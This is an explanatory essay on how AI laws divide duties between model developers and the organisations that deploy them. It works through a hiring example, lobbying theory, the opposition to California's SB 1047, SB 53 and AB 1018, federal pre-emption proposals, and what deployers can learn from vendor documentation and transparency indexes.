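# How duties on organisations that use AI change the politics of regulating the companies that build it

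## Developers, deployers and the duties a law can give them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) regulate two main kinds of organisation. A developer (a "provider" in the European Union's AI Act) builds an AI model or system and makes it available to others. A deployer uses an AI system in its own work, as an employer, hospital, bank or school might. Legislators can put duties on developers, deployers or both. Their choice largely determines who pays to comply, who lobbies against the law and who is held responsible when a system harms somebody.

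The choice matters most for consequential decisions, meaning those on access to a job, loan, home, insurance, education, health care or public benefit. The organisation that makes such a decision has often bought the software behind it from someone else. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) traces how this came about. In the early years of machine learning, one organisation usually collected the data, trained the model and tested it. Outsourcing grew over two decades and sped up after 2022 with general-purpose models, which can be used for many tasks and whose makers do not know every use customers will find for them.

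### One rejected applicant

Suppose a laboratory trains a general-purpose language model and sells access to it. A vendor of recruitment software trains the model further on old applications, adds a parser that pulls dates and job titles from CVs, and sells the result as a tool that scores each applicant from 0 to 100. An employer buys the tool and sets it to reject everyone who scores below 70. An applicant scores 64 and gets a rejection email the same evening.

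The laboratory is a developer and the employer is a deployer. The vendor stands between them as a downstream modifier, a firm that adapts someone else's model and sells or uses the result. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) includes in this group both firms that retrain a model and firms that build software around an unchanged one. There are thousands of these firms, partly because adapting a model is cheap. In research the paper cites, further training typically cost under 1% as much as the original training.

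The vendor is the laboratory's customer, but to the employer it is the maker of the tool, and a statute may well treat it as the tool's developer. If the employer retrains the tool on its own past hires, it becomes a modifier. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that under the EU AI Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system (one subject to stricter duties because of its intended use) counts as its provider. Writers also use "developer" and "deployer" inconsistently. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the vendor the "deployer" and the employer the "user".

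The last three links of the chain appear in a real lawsuit. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that screened applicants with software from Workday. All of them turned him down, often within minutes. Mobley sued Workday in 2023 and named no employer in the complaint (Chang, 2026, *Algorithm as Agent*). A June 2026 decision let parts of the case continue, but no court has made a final ruling on whether the tools discriminated.

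### What each party knows and controls

The laboratory that builds a model controls its training data and the later training that shapes its responses. It knows the model's general weaknesses, but not that a recruiter is using the model to sort CVs, unless someone tells it. Its training choices still affect applicants. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited fourteen language models by having them screen paired applications under names associated with White or Black applicants. GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model, favoured the White names by 2.12 percentage points. Every newer model showed either no significant gap or a gap in favour of the Black names, the largest being 3.01 points. Because only one model in the set dates from 2023, this is weak evidence of a trend over time. It is better evidence that models differ, so a vendor that swaps one model for another could reverse the direction of its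 tool's bias without changing its own code.

The vendor decides what the tool extracts from a CV, how it turns that into a score, and what the default settings are. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited makers of recruitment tools in 2023 and 2024. Its report *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) found that some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and that others guessed an applicant's gender or ethnicity, sometimes from the name alone. The ICO considers such guesses too inaccurate for monitoring, so a vendor that wants to check its own tool for bias is short of usable data.

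The employer picks the tool, writes the advert that attracts applicants, sets the threshold, and either makes the final decision or lets the tool make it. It cannot read the vendor's decision rules, but Chang points out that it can still reconfigure or switch off features, audit the tool's outputs, override individual results and end the contract.

The threshold an employer sets can create a disparity that the vendor's tests would not have shown. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and the tool's scores run a little lower for women. At a threshold of 50, 400 men and 360 women get through, so women pass at 90% of the men's rate. This satisfies the "four-fifths rule" in US employment guidelines, under which a rate below 80% of the best-placed group's counts as adverse impact and the employer has to show that its procedure is job-related. If the employer then raises the threshold to 70 to get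 a shorter list, 100 men and 68 women get through, and the ratio falls to 68%, though the scores have not changed. If the vendor tested at 50, its report that the tool complied was accurate, even though the employer is discriminating by using it at 70.

In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) argue that a parser, a ranking algorithm and an employer's threshold may each look unbiased alone but discriminate together, and that no single party sees enough of the chain to tell which part to fix. They reviewed literature and legal texts but did not test a working product, so their paper shows that the problem can happen but not how often it does.

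An applicant knows their own CV and the outcome, and finding out more is hard even with a lawyer. In May 2026 a magistrate judge in the Workday case refused to make the vendor hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Yet some of the third parties the plaintiffs had subpoenaed told them to ask Workday, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*.

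### The duties

A law can impose at least eight kinds of duty on the parties in this chain.

| Duty | Who could perform it in the example | What that party needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Testing: measuring errors and differences between groups, before and during use | The laboratory for the model, the vendor for the tool, the employer for its own applicants | The vendor needs the employer's threshold and realistic applications; the employer needs the scores |
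| Documentation: a record of what the system is for, what went into it and where it fails | The laboratory and the vendor | The vendor needs the laboratory's account of the model |
| Duty of care: reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm | All three, each for its own part | Enough knowledge of the other parts to foresee the harm |
| Impact assessment: a written analysis of the harm a system may do, made before or during use | The employer; the vendor can draft a general one | The vendor's documentation and test results |
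| Notice: telling applicants that an AI system took part, and perhaps why it scored them low | The employer, or the vendor if the contract provides for it | The factors behind the score |
| Human review: a person who reads the application and can change the result | The employer | Reasons for the score and a way to override it |
| Incident reporting: telling an authority or the public about harm | The employer for single cases, the vendor for patterns across customers | The vendor needs employers to pass on complaints |
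| Liability for damages: paying the person harmed | Any of the three | Records that show what caused the rejection |

Almost all of these duties depend on information that another party holds. If a law requires an employer to write an impact assessment but doesn't require the vendor to supply documentation, the employer has to rely on the vendor's sales material.

Human review is the duty that falls most clearly on the employer, because a vendor can build an override button but only the employer can pay someone to read the CVs. In practice, this review is weak. In *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), the ICO warns applicants that if they score below a set threshold, they may be rejected before a recruiter can look at their application. The ICO also took evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, and concluded in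 *Recruitment rewired* that many of those automating recruitment probably rely on decisions with no meaningful human involvement. These employers volunteered to talk, so the rest may well be no better.

Incident reporting raises a different difficulty because a single rejection does not look like an incident. The employer sees one disappointed applicant, while the vendor, with hundreds of customers, could see that the tool rejects women more often at high thresholds if it collected the results. Companies seldom volunteer such information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 publicly recorded AI incidents with the securities filings of the companies that provided or deployed the systems, and found that those companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. A law that requires reporting must also specify who receives the reports. Under the EU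 AI Act, providers report serious incidents to the authorities, and the public does not see the reports.

A duty of care depends on what a party could foresee. The laboratory in the example might argue that it sold a general-purpose model and did not know anyone would use it to screen job applicants. That argument is much weaker if its marketing mentions recruitment.

Unlike the other seven, liability prescribes no particular step and takes effect after the harm, but its supporters expect it to change behaviour beforehand. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the standard economic analysis of accident law, which holds that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm most cheaply, and that where several parties can each reduce it, any party that faces no liability will spend too little on prevention. In the hiring example all three companies can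 reduce the harm, which on this reasoning is a case for making all three liable.

### Four ways to divide them

Legislators can place the duties on developers only. Williams and colleagues see the appeal of this for laws aimed at the most powerful models, because it keeps the regulated group small and well resourced, but they doubt that a laboratory can predict every modification its customers will make. A law that covers only the laboratory does not reach the vendor's scoring or the employer's threshold. If "developer" includes the vendor, the law reaches the design of the tool, but the employer can still set the threshold at 70 and have nobody read the CVs.

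The opposite choice is to regulate only deployers. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, requires employers to commission a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, publish a summary and notify candidates. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that the law puts no obligation on vendors, who can decline to take part in an audit by citing trade secrets. A rejected applicant at least knows to complain to the employer, though the employer may be unable to explain the rejection.

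A law can also give developers and deployers separate lists of duties, as the EU AI Act does and as Colorado's 2024 act did before it was replaced. The vendor documents and tests the system, the employer assesses its use and notifies applicants, and a regulator can check each company against its list. This approach is weak in the case of the moved threshold, where both companies may have done everything on their lists and the women who scored below 70 are still rejected. Those applicants would have to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

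Finally, a law can make developers and deployers share liability for the same harm. Product liability already works roughly like this. According to *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), everyone in the chain of commerce is liable to the injured person, and the court lets them sort out who ultimately pays. Under shared liability, the applicant would not have to prove which component failed. But a company may have to pay for a fault it could neither see nor correct, which is why Reed and colleagues object to putting the whole burden on any one party.

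When the vendor and the employer share liability, how much the applicant can collect depends on how the law divides it. Suppose the rejection cost the applicant $100,000 and a court puts 60% of the blame on the vendor and 40% on the employer. Under joint and several liability, the applicant can collect the full $100,000 from either company, which must then recover the other's share itself. Under fault allocation, the vendor owes $60,000 and the employer $40,000, so the applicant goes without the $60,000 if the vendor is bankrupt. The companies may also have agreed to an indemnity, a contract term that requires one to cover the other's legal losses. This changes which company bears the loss but doesn't affect the applicant's claim.

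Each way of dividing duties also draws different organisations into the fight over the law. Duties on laboratories affect a small number of firms, while duties on deployers affect every employer that screens CVs by machine, along with banks, hospitals and schools if the law covers their decisions. Williams and colleagues, writing about downstream modifiers, warn that widening a law's scope in this way can make it hard to pass. So it matters both whom an allocation adds to or removes from the law's opponents and what the applicant who scored 64 can find out, contest or recover under it.

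## How the choice of whom to regulate decides who opposes a law

Economists and political scientists have asked since the 1960s who will organise to fight a law and who will put up with it. The two best-known answers come from Mancur Olson and James Q. Wilson, and both lead to fairly definite predictions about AI laws that bind developers and those that bind deployers. American state legislatures have now debated enough bills of each type to compare the predictions with what happened.

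### Why small groups lobby more easily

Olson, an economist, pointed out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when lobbying defeats a costly bill, all the companies it would have regulated benefit, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying. Each company therefore has a reason to let the others pay. Small groups can overcome this problem because one member may have so much at stake that it will fund the whole campaign. In a large group whose members each have little at stake, often nobody acts, even when their combined loss would be larger than a small group's.

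Suppose an AI law would cost the companies it regulates $100 million in total, and a $1 million lobbying campaign would cut its chance of passing by ten percentage points. If the law covers five laboratories equally, each stands to lose $20 million. The campaign is worth $2 million to each, so any one of them would pay for it alone. If the law covers 10,000 employers equally, each stands to lose $10,000 and the campaign is worth $1,000 to each. Together the employers would gain $10 million from the campaign, but no single employer will pay $1 million for it.

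Olson also explained why some large groups lobby anyway. Firms join a trade association for things that only members get, such as training, insurance or legal advice. The association spends part of their dues on lobbying, so it doesn't have to persuade them to fund a campaign separately.

In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), Wilson, a political scientist, sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits each fall on a few or on many.

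| Who pays | Who gains | Wilson's term | What he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Entrepreneurial politics | The payers fight hard, and the law passes only if a politician or campaigner can rouse the public |
| Many | Many | Majoritarian politics | Little organised opposition, so popular proposals tend to pass |
| Many | Few | Client politics | The gainers lobby quietly and usually win |
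| Few | Few | Interest-group politics | Two organised sides bargain, and neither gets everything |

A law that regulates only AI developers puts its cost on a few companies and might benefit a great many people, so it should meet fierce opposition and need a determined sponsor. A law that regulates only deployers should be easier to pass, because it spreads its cost over every employer, bank and hospital that uses the software. A law that regulates both gives developers as much reason to fight as a developer-only law would, and also gives them thousands of potential allies. A law that shields developers from liability is client politics, because a few companies gain while the cost falls on deployers and injured people, most of whom will not notice until something goes wrong.

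Deployers are better organised to oppose a law than these predictions imply. Hospitals, banks, insurers, staffing agencies and schools had trade associations long before anyone sold them AI. If a hospital association already employs a lobbyist, opposing one more bill takes perhaps a few days of that lobbyist's time. The free-rider problem that should have kept deployers quiet, and made a law regulating them easier to pass, is therefore mostly solved before a bill is introduced.

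The association can then join the developers in trying to defeat the bill, or join consumer groups in asking legislators to move the duties to the vendors. Defeating the bill is simpler, since all the members can agree on it and it leaves the vendors no new costs to pass on. Moving the duties makes more sense once some law looks certain to pass, or when the members fear that they will be the ones taken to court.

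### Who signed up against three California bills

California's legislative committees list the organisations that register for or against a bill, so each side can be roughly counted. SB 1047, a 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, would have bound developers of the most expensive models. SB 53 was Wiener's narrower second attempt in 2025. AB 1018, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, put duties on both developers and deployers of systems that make consequential decisions.

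The registers appear in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the same committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) and the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The counts below include groups that would drop their opposition if the bill's author amended it.

| Sector of the registered opponents | SB 1047, June 2024 | SB 53, September 2025 | AB 1018, July 2025 |
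|---|---|---|---|
| Technology and telecommunications | 7 | 6 | 15 |
| Health care and life sciences | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Insurance | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Lending and credit | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Staffing and human resources | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Education | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Chambers of commerce and general business groups | 4 | 2 | 15 |
| Other industries | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| All opponents | 21 | 9 | 66 |
| All supporters | 39 | 56 | 57 |

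Fourteen of AB 1018's opponents had also objected to SB 1047. The other 52 were new and included the California Hospital Association, Kaiser Permanente, Delta Dental, the California Credit Union League and the American Staffing Association. The University of California supported SB 53, which offered it a share in a new public computing cluster, and opposed AB 1018, which would have regulated it as an employer, a hospital operator and a school.

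This is decent evidence that duties on deployers bring in new opponents, though it cannot isolate the effect. AB 1018 covered sixteen kinds of decision, from dental insurance to elections, and any bill that broad would have drawn opposition. Registering opposition also takes little effort. Ten of the 66 were local chambers of commerce, including those of Rocklin and Folsom. The Flasher Barricade Association, a trade group for roadwork safety firms, registered against SB 1047, which could hardly have affected its members directly. It probably did so because the California Chamber of Commerce ran a coalition and other associations added their names.

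The registers also omit some of the strongest opponents. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were not on the June 2024 list, but all four later fought SB 1047. The bill failed even though it had nearly twice as many registered supporters as opponents.

The supporters also complicate Wilson's scheme. Applicants and borrowers are scattered, but unions and legal-aid organisations spoke for them. The Service Employees International Union co-sponsored AB 1018, and 56 other groups joined it. With organised interests on both sides, the fight looked much more like interest-group politics than majoritarian politics.

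### SB 1047 and the firms it did not bind

SB 1047 would have regulated only developers, but others opposed it too. Its June 2024 version applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, which the Assembly committee described as not yet known to exist. A developer would have had to write a safety protocol, assess whether the model could cause mass casualties or comparable harm, and be able to shut down the copies it controlled. The state Senate had passed the bill 32 to 1.

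The bill would have required almost nothing of start-ups, but their investors expected it to burden them anyway. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a business coalition told legislators that the effects would reach start-ups, small businesses and academics. It argued that developers who could be liable for what strangers did with modified copies of their models would stop releasing them openly, and firms that build on open models would lose access to them. The coalition compared this liability to making an engine designer guarantee that nobody would ever put the engine in a dangerous car.

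Losing access to a model is a greater threat than a price rise, which helps to explain why firms with no compliance costs cared so much. By Olson's argument, thousands of small start-ups should still have struggled to organise, but their investors organised for them. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator each hold stakes in large numbers of young companies, so a cost that is small for each start-up adds up to a large one for its backer. Fortune (2024) reported that both firms, as well as OpenAI, had registered lobbyists on the bill. In a letter to Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the bill would hinder investment and weaken the American lead in AI.

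Start-ups were divided. Registered supporters included two venture firms and several small AI companies, among them Elicit and Causative Labs.

Wiener replied to the downstream argument that the bill reached only companies spending more than $100 million on training, or more than $10 million on further training of an existing large model. The Assembly committee added that the shutdown duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control, so downloaded models would keep working. The Chamber also overstated the liability. The bill barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an *unreasonable* risk of catastrophic harm, which is much narrower than automatic liability for anything a third party does.

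But the same committee, which backed the bill, found a weakness in the part that most worried open-model developers. Under the June text, the original developer stayed responsible for a modified version until someone had used 3 × 10^25 operations to retrain it, nearly a third of the threshold for a new model. Far less training can change a model. OpenAI had told its customers that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens (word fragments), while leaked figures suggested that GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion. A customer could therefore change a model considerably and leave its maker responsible for the result. The committee doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such versions.

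Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, at the end of a campaign against the bill led by developers and their investors. In his veto message he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost and ignored whether anyone was using them in high-risk settings, which is an argument for considering how models are deployed.

### The developer laws that passed

Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener built SB 53 on their report. The new bill required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. As concessions, Wiener dropped independent audits, raised the revenue threshold for the full set of duties from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Senate voted 37 to 0 for the bill and the Assembly 45 to 7 (California Legislature, *Artificial intelligence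 models*, 2025), and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

The fall from 21 opponents to nine came with a much weaker bill, so it cannot all be credited to the choice of whom to regulate. One large developer, Anthropic, supported SB 53. It wrote that the bill would formalise what it and other leading laboratories already did, and that without the bill competition might push companies to cut back their safety programmes. A company that already bears a cost has something to gain when the law imposes it on rivals, so Wilson's "few who pay" do not always want the same thing.

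New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law.

Illinois went further in 2026 and made large developers pay for an independent audit every year. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*) and the House unanimously (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) counts it as the third state law of its kind.

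Wiener had to drop audits, among other provisions, in California, which suggests that resistance to them has weakened, or that it matters less in a state with fewer AI companies. A developer that already publishes a safety framework for California and New York has less to lose from a third state's law than it had from the first.

### The bills that reached deployers

Bauer-Kahan has tried to regulate automated decisions in California since 2023. AB 331 died in committee that year, and AB 2930 died in 2024 without a Senate floor vote. AB 1018 passed the Assembly in June 2025 by 50 votes to 16. The version that reached the Senate Judiciary Committee a month later required developers to test their systems for accuracy and disparate impact, hire an independent auditor and pass the results to customers. Deployers had to notify people before and after a decision and let them opt out, correct errors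 and appeal. A deployer whose system affected more than 6,000 people in three years also needed its own audit.

Some of the deployers' objections were reasonable. The credit unions and other lenders pointed out that federal law already requires creditors to explain a refusal and lets applicants dispute the data behind it. They also said that appeals would require underwriting mortgages by hand, which the industry has rarely done in nearly three decades. The state's Judicial Council, which makes policy for the courts, also opposed the bill.

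Hospitals and Kaiser wrote a joint letter with Epic Systems, which sells software to hospitals. According to CalMatters (2025), they complained about costs and patient care, and about the audits that developers would have to buy. Hospitals that wanted the duties moved to developers would have little reason to object to those audits. But the signatories may have expected Epic to pass the cost on to its customers, and the largest health systems also build their own tools, which would make them developers under the act.

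Bauer-Kahan gave way on most of this. She removed the opt-out, dropped the audits of deployers, and postponed the audits of developers to 2030. She also exempted financial firms from the developer duties for their own lending systems. The Chamber's coalition had asked for an end to audits of both deployers and developers, so the deployers gained more than the developers. More concessions followed in September 2025, when amendments took generative AI out of the bill, but she still paused it that month.

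Bloomberg Government's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) attributed the result to technology companies. StateScoop reported that the Business Software Alliance (BSA), whose members include Microsoft and Workday, led a campaign against the bill. The hospitals and lenders may have added numbers and local connections to a campaign that the vendors were running.

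AB 1018 came back in August 2026 with amendments that the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026) described as a substantial narrowing. By 1 September, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1018*, developers would do the impact assessments and deployers would mainly make disclosures. Another late amendment at least partly exempted organisations covered by the federal health privacy law. But the bill missed the end-of-session deadline in the Senate and is dead, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, which still lists the association as opposed.

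Exempting deployers one sector at a time did not save the bill. After hospitals and banks won their concessions, vendors still had reason to oppose the bill, which now contained less that unions and consumer groups wanted.

Other states have had the same difficulty, though the evidence from them is less detailed. In February 2025, Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, which divided duties between developers and deployers of high-risk systems. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on 24 March, arguing that the burden would fall hardest on small firms without compliance departments.

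Texas Representative Giovanni Capriglione first filed HB 1709, which would have imposed impact assessments and a duty of care on private developers and deployers. After business groups objected, he replaced it with HB 149, which kept bans on a short list of intentional abuses and put most of the disclosure duties on government agencies. HB 149 passed easily and took effect in January 2026. The two bills are the closest thing to a before-and-after test of how cutting deployers' duties affects opposition, but the test is flawed because Capriglione also cut developers' duties.

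Connecticut is a partial exception. Organised opposition makes a law harder to pass, but it did not prevent one there. Senator James Maroney's bills on developers and deployers passed the state Senate in 2024 and 2025 and then stalled in the House, largely because Governor Ned Lamont opposed them. In 2026 Lamont signed a broad AI law, SB 5, even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, had asked for a veto. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) lists the signing among a series of industry defeats.

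Deployers and consumer groups did not ally against the vendors in any of these states. Colorado came closer in 2025, when businesses split over shared liability. In Europe, associations of small firms have lobbied for duties on the makers of the models those firms buy.

### What developers' groups ask for

Most developers' associations ask for laws that make each company answer for its own role, not laws that regulate only deployers. BSA argued in a 2023 policy paper, *AI Developers and Deployers: An Important Distinction*, that the law should give developers and deployers separate duties. A developer can describe how it trained and tested a system, while only the deployer knows how it is using that system and on whom. BSA compared this to privacy law, which already treats a company that decides how to use personal data differently from one that processes the data on its behalf.

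Recorded Future News reported in 2024 that Workday, the software vendor that Derek Mobley is suing over his job applications, had helped to draft automated-decision bills in several states. Critics objected to wording that covered a tool only if it was the "controlling factor" in a decision. An employer could avoid coverage by keeping a recruiter nominally in charge. Workday could reply that it was supporting regulation of its own products when many companies were trying to block regulation, and that a vendor knows which tests are feasible.

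Trade groups have used the role argument in whichever way protected the original developer. In 2024 the Chamber's coalition opposed SB 1047 on behalf of the small firms downstream. A year later the Chamber, CCIA and TechNet, another technology trade group, asked Wiener to state in SB 53 that a developer's obligations end once an unaffiliated company has substantially modified the model. That would leave the modifier, often one of the same small firms, responsible for the result. Both positions are defensible, and the committee's figures on retraining support the second. But a chamber of commerce that represents laboratories, start-ups and employers can't easily argue for moving a duty from one member to another, while all its members can agree on having no law.

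The case for separate roles is that a company should be responsible for what it can see and change. If a vendor had to pay for every customer's misuse, it would raise prices, restrict what customers could do or refuse to sell to risky ones, and the effect would be worst for open models. The case against is that the parties disagree about what each one's role is. A vendor chooses the default threshold and the wording of the manual, so an employer who follows both has exercised little independent judgment. TechEquity, a co-sponsor of AB 1018, wants developers, vendors and deployers all to bear the burden of proving that their tools do no harm.

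### Federal shields for developers

Several U.S. federal proposals would protect developers, some by limiting their liability and others by overriding state law. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would make a developer immune from civil liability for an AI product's errors when a "learned professional", such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product in serving a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the system and its tests, and the specification that sets out how the model should behave. It would also have to document known failures for the professionals who use the product.

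This trades information for immunity, which has some merit. A doctor is licensed and insured, and can check an output against the condition of the patient in the room. The doctor would also learn more from a published account of a model's weaknesses than many deployers learn now. But a disclosed average error rate does not show which answers are wrong. If the doctor acted reasonably and the model was at fault, the patient might recover nothing from the doctor or the developer.

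Under Wilson's scheme, the bill is client politics and should have advanced with little opposition, but PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* shows it still in committee. Doctors and lawyers, perhaps the best-organised deployers in the country, would take on the risk.

The attempt to override state laws wholesale went worse. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would also have hurt the states themselves, and governors and attorneys general of both parties had campaigned against it. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws.

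In March 2026 the White House published *A National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a list of recommendations to Congress. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) summarises it as a call for targeted pre-emption (federal law displacing state law) with warnings against vague standards and open-ended liability. The framework recommends that states should not penalise developers when third parties use their models unlawfully. It also proposes grants and tax incentives for small businesses to adopt AI, which would give deployers a stake in the framework too.

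The third-party rule seems less modest when the third party is the employer in the hiring example than when it is a criminal misusing a chatbot. If the vendor ships its tool with a default threshold of 70 and the employer leaves it there, the employer may be breaking discrimination law, and the vendor could argue that the unlawful conduct was the employer's alone. The vendor's protection would depend on whether the statute counted it as a developer and whether setting a default counted as its own conduct.

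CCIA argues for pre-emption on economic grounds. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills and 131 enactments in 2025, and estimated that pre-emption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. The number of enactments is better evidence of a burden, although many state AI laws are narrow. Differing definitions of "developer" and "deployer" burden a company that operates in fifty states, even if each law is sensible.

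Congress has since moved towards bills that combine duties on developers with limits on state regulation. A draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. Unions and consumer advocates objected, and House Democrats rejected it within hours of its release, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

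Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill in July, the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of models above 10^26 operations. Its first version would have barred states from placing new risk transparency, audit and incident reporting obligations on AI developers. On 19 November Trahan's office released a summary of a rewrite that would make the federal rules a minimum and let stricter state laws stand. CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, has argued for a single national standard, which a federal minimum would not provide. Broadband Breakfast noted on 29 November that the full text of the rewrite was not yet public.

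The July version would also have changed whom the states could regulate, because it barred new state duties on developers in those three areas but did not mention employers, hospitals or banks. State legislators who still wanted to act on AI would have had to regulate the deployers, and to face the associations that opposed AB 1018.

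## What a deployer can find out about a model it did not build

A law that binds deployers works only if they can learn enough about their software to comply. An employer that buys a CV-scoring tool can learn about it in five ways: reading the vendor's documents, questioning the vendor, running test applications through the tool, checking its results on the employer's own applicants, and monitoring it in use. How much the employer learns depends first on what the vendor and the laboratory that built the model let it see.

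### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) classifies access to an AI system using terms from software testing. It adds "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how a company built the system and how people use it.

| Level | What the tester has | What the tester can do with it | Who has it in the hiring example |
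|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Run test cases and try to provoke failures | The employer, if the vendor allows test applications |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words | Search for failures more efficiently | Perhaps the vendor, if the laboratory's interface supplies it |
| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and everything it computes | Study why the model fails, or retrain it to find hidden abilities | The laboratory, and the vendor if it uses a model with published weights |
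| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, internal test results | Trace a fault to the data or to a design choice | The laboratory for the model, the vendor for the tool |

White-box access includes the two levels above it in the table. A tester can have outside-the-box access without any of the others, and an employer that reads a vendor's brochure has a very weak form of it.

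Writers do not all define white-, grey- and black-box access the same way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a paper on investigating AI failures, gives a company that deploys someone else's model as its standard example of grey-box access. Such a company has the logs, the prompts and the records of what the system did, but not the weights or the training data. That fits a company that builds its own tool on a laboratory's model. An employer that rents a finished tool usually has less, because the vendor runs the software and keeps most of those records.

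### What the vendor writes down

The best evidence on vendors' documents comes from American local government. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 public bodies, asks vendors to fill in a FactSheet with 23 open questions about their system. Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, scored 39 completed FactSheets on a three-point scale and interviewed 19 vendors and public officials.

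Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 got full marks on that. On training data, 22 got the lowest mark, for answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". Twenty-one FactSheets contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. Another vendor reported 90% accuracy in internal testing but did not describe the test. A buyer can do little with that figure, since a tool that was right for 95% of the applicants in a large group and 70% of those in a group a quarter of the size would be 90% accurate overall.

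Some vendors said they wrote so little because their methods were their main advantage over competitors, who could use public-records laws to obtain anything sent to a government. The coalition also publishes the FactSheets in a searchable register, so vendors treat them partly as advertising. The coalition checks that vendors have answered every question but leaves buyers to judge the answers. Some agencies rely instead on security and management certificates, which don't cover bias.

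These FactSheets are voluntary and mostly public, so vendors have good reason to keep them brief. A bank that signs a confidentiality agreement may well get more detail, as may customers of a vendor that is legally required to document its system. Kuehnert and colleagues suspect that mandatory self-reporting would share some of these weaknesses, but they did not study a mandatory scheme.

### What the laboratory tells the vendor

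Some of the vendors could not have answered the questions about training data because they had built their products on a laboratory's model, such as GPT-4, and the laboratory had not told them what data it had used.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much AI companies publish. The researchers checked 13 companies against 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on what went into the company's main model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use. Seven companies wrote reports on themselves. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 89% of them. The companies could then dispute the results or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

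The final scores averaged 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Writer 72 and AI21 Labs 66. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last at 14. The averages by topic are more useful to a deployer than these overall scores.

| Topic | Average score |
|---|---|
| Size, languages and subject matter of the training data | 15% |
| Risks and tests for them | 32% |
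| Safeguards built into the model | 37% |
| Permitted and prohibited uses | 69% |
| Releases, versions and terms of use | 69% |
| Safeguards for companies that build on the model | 75% |

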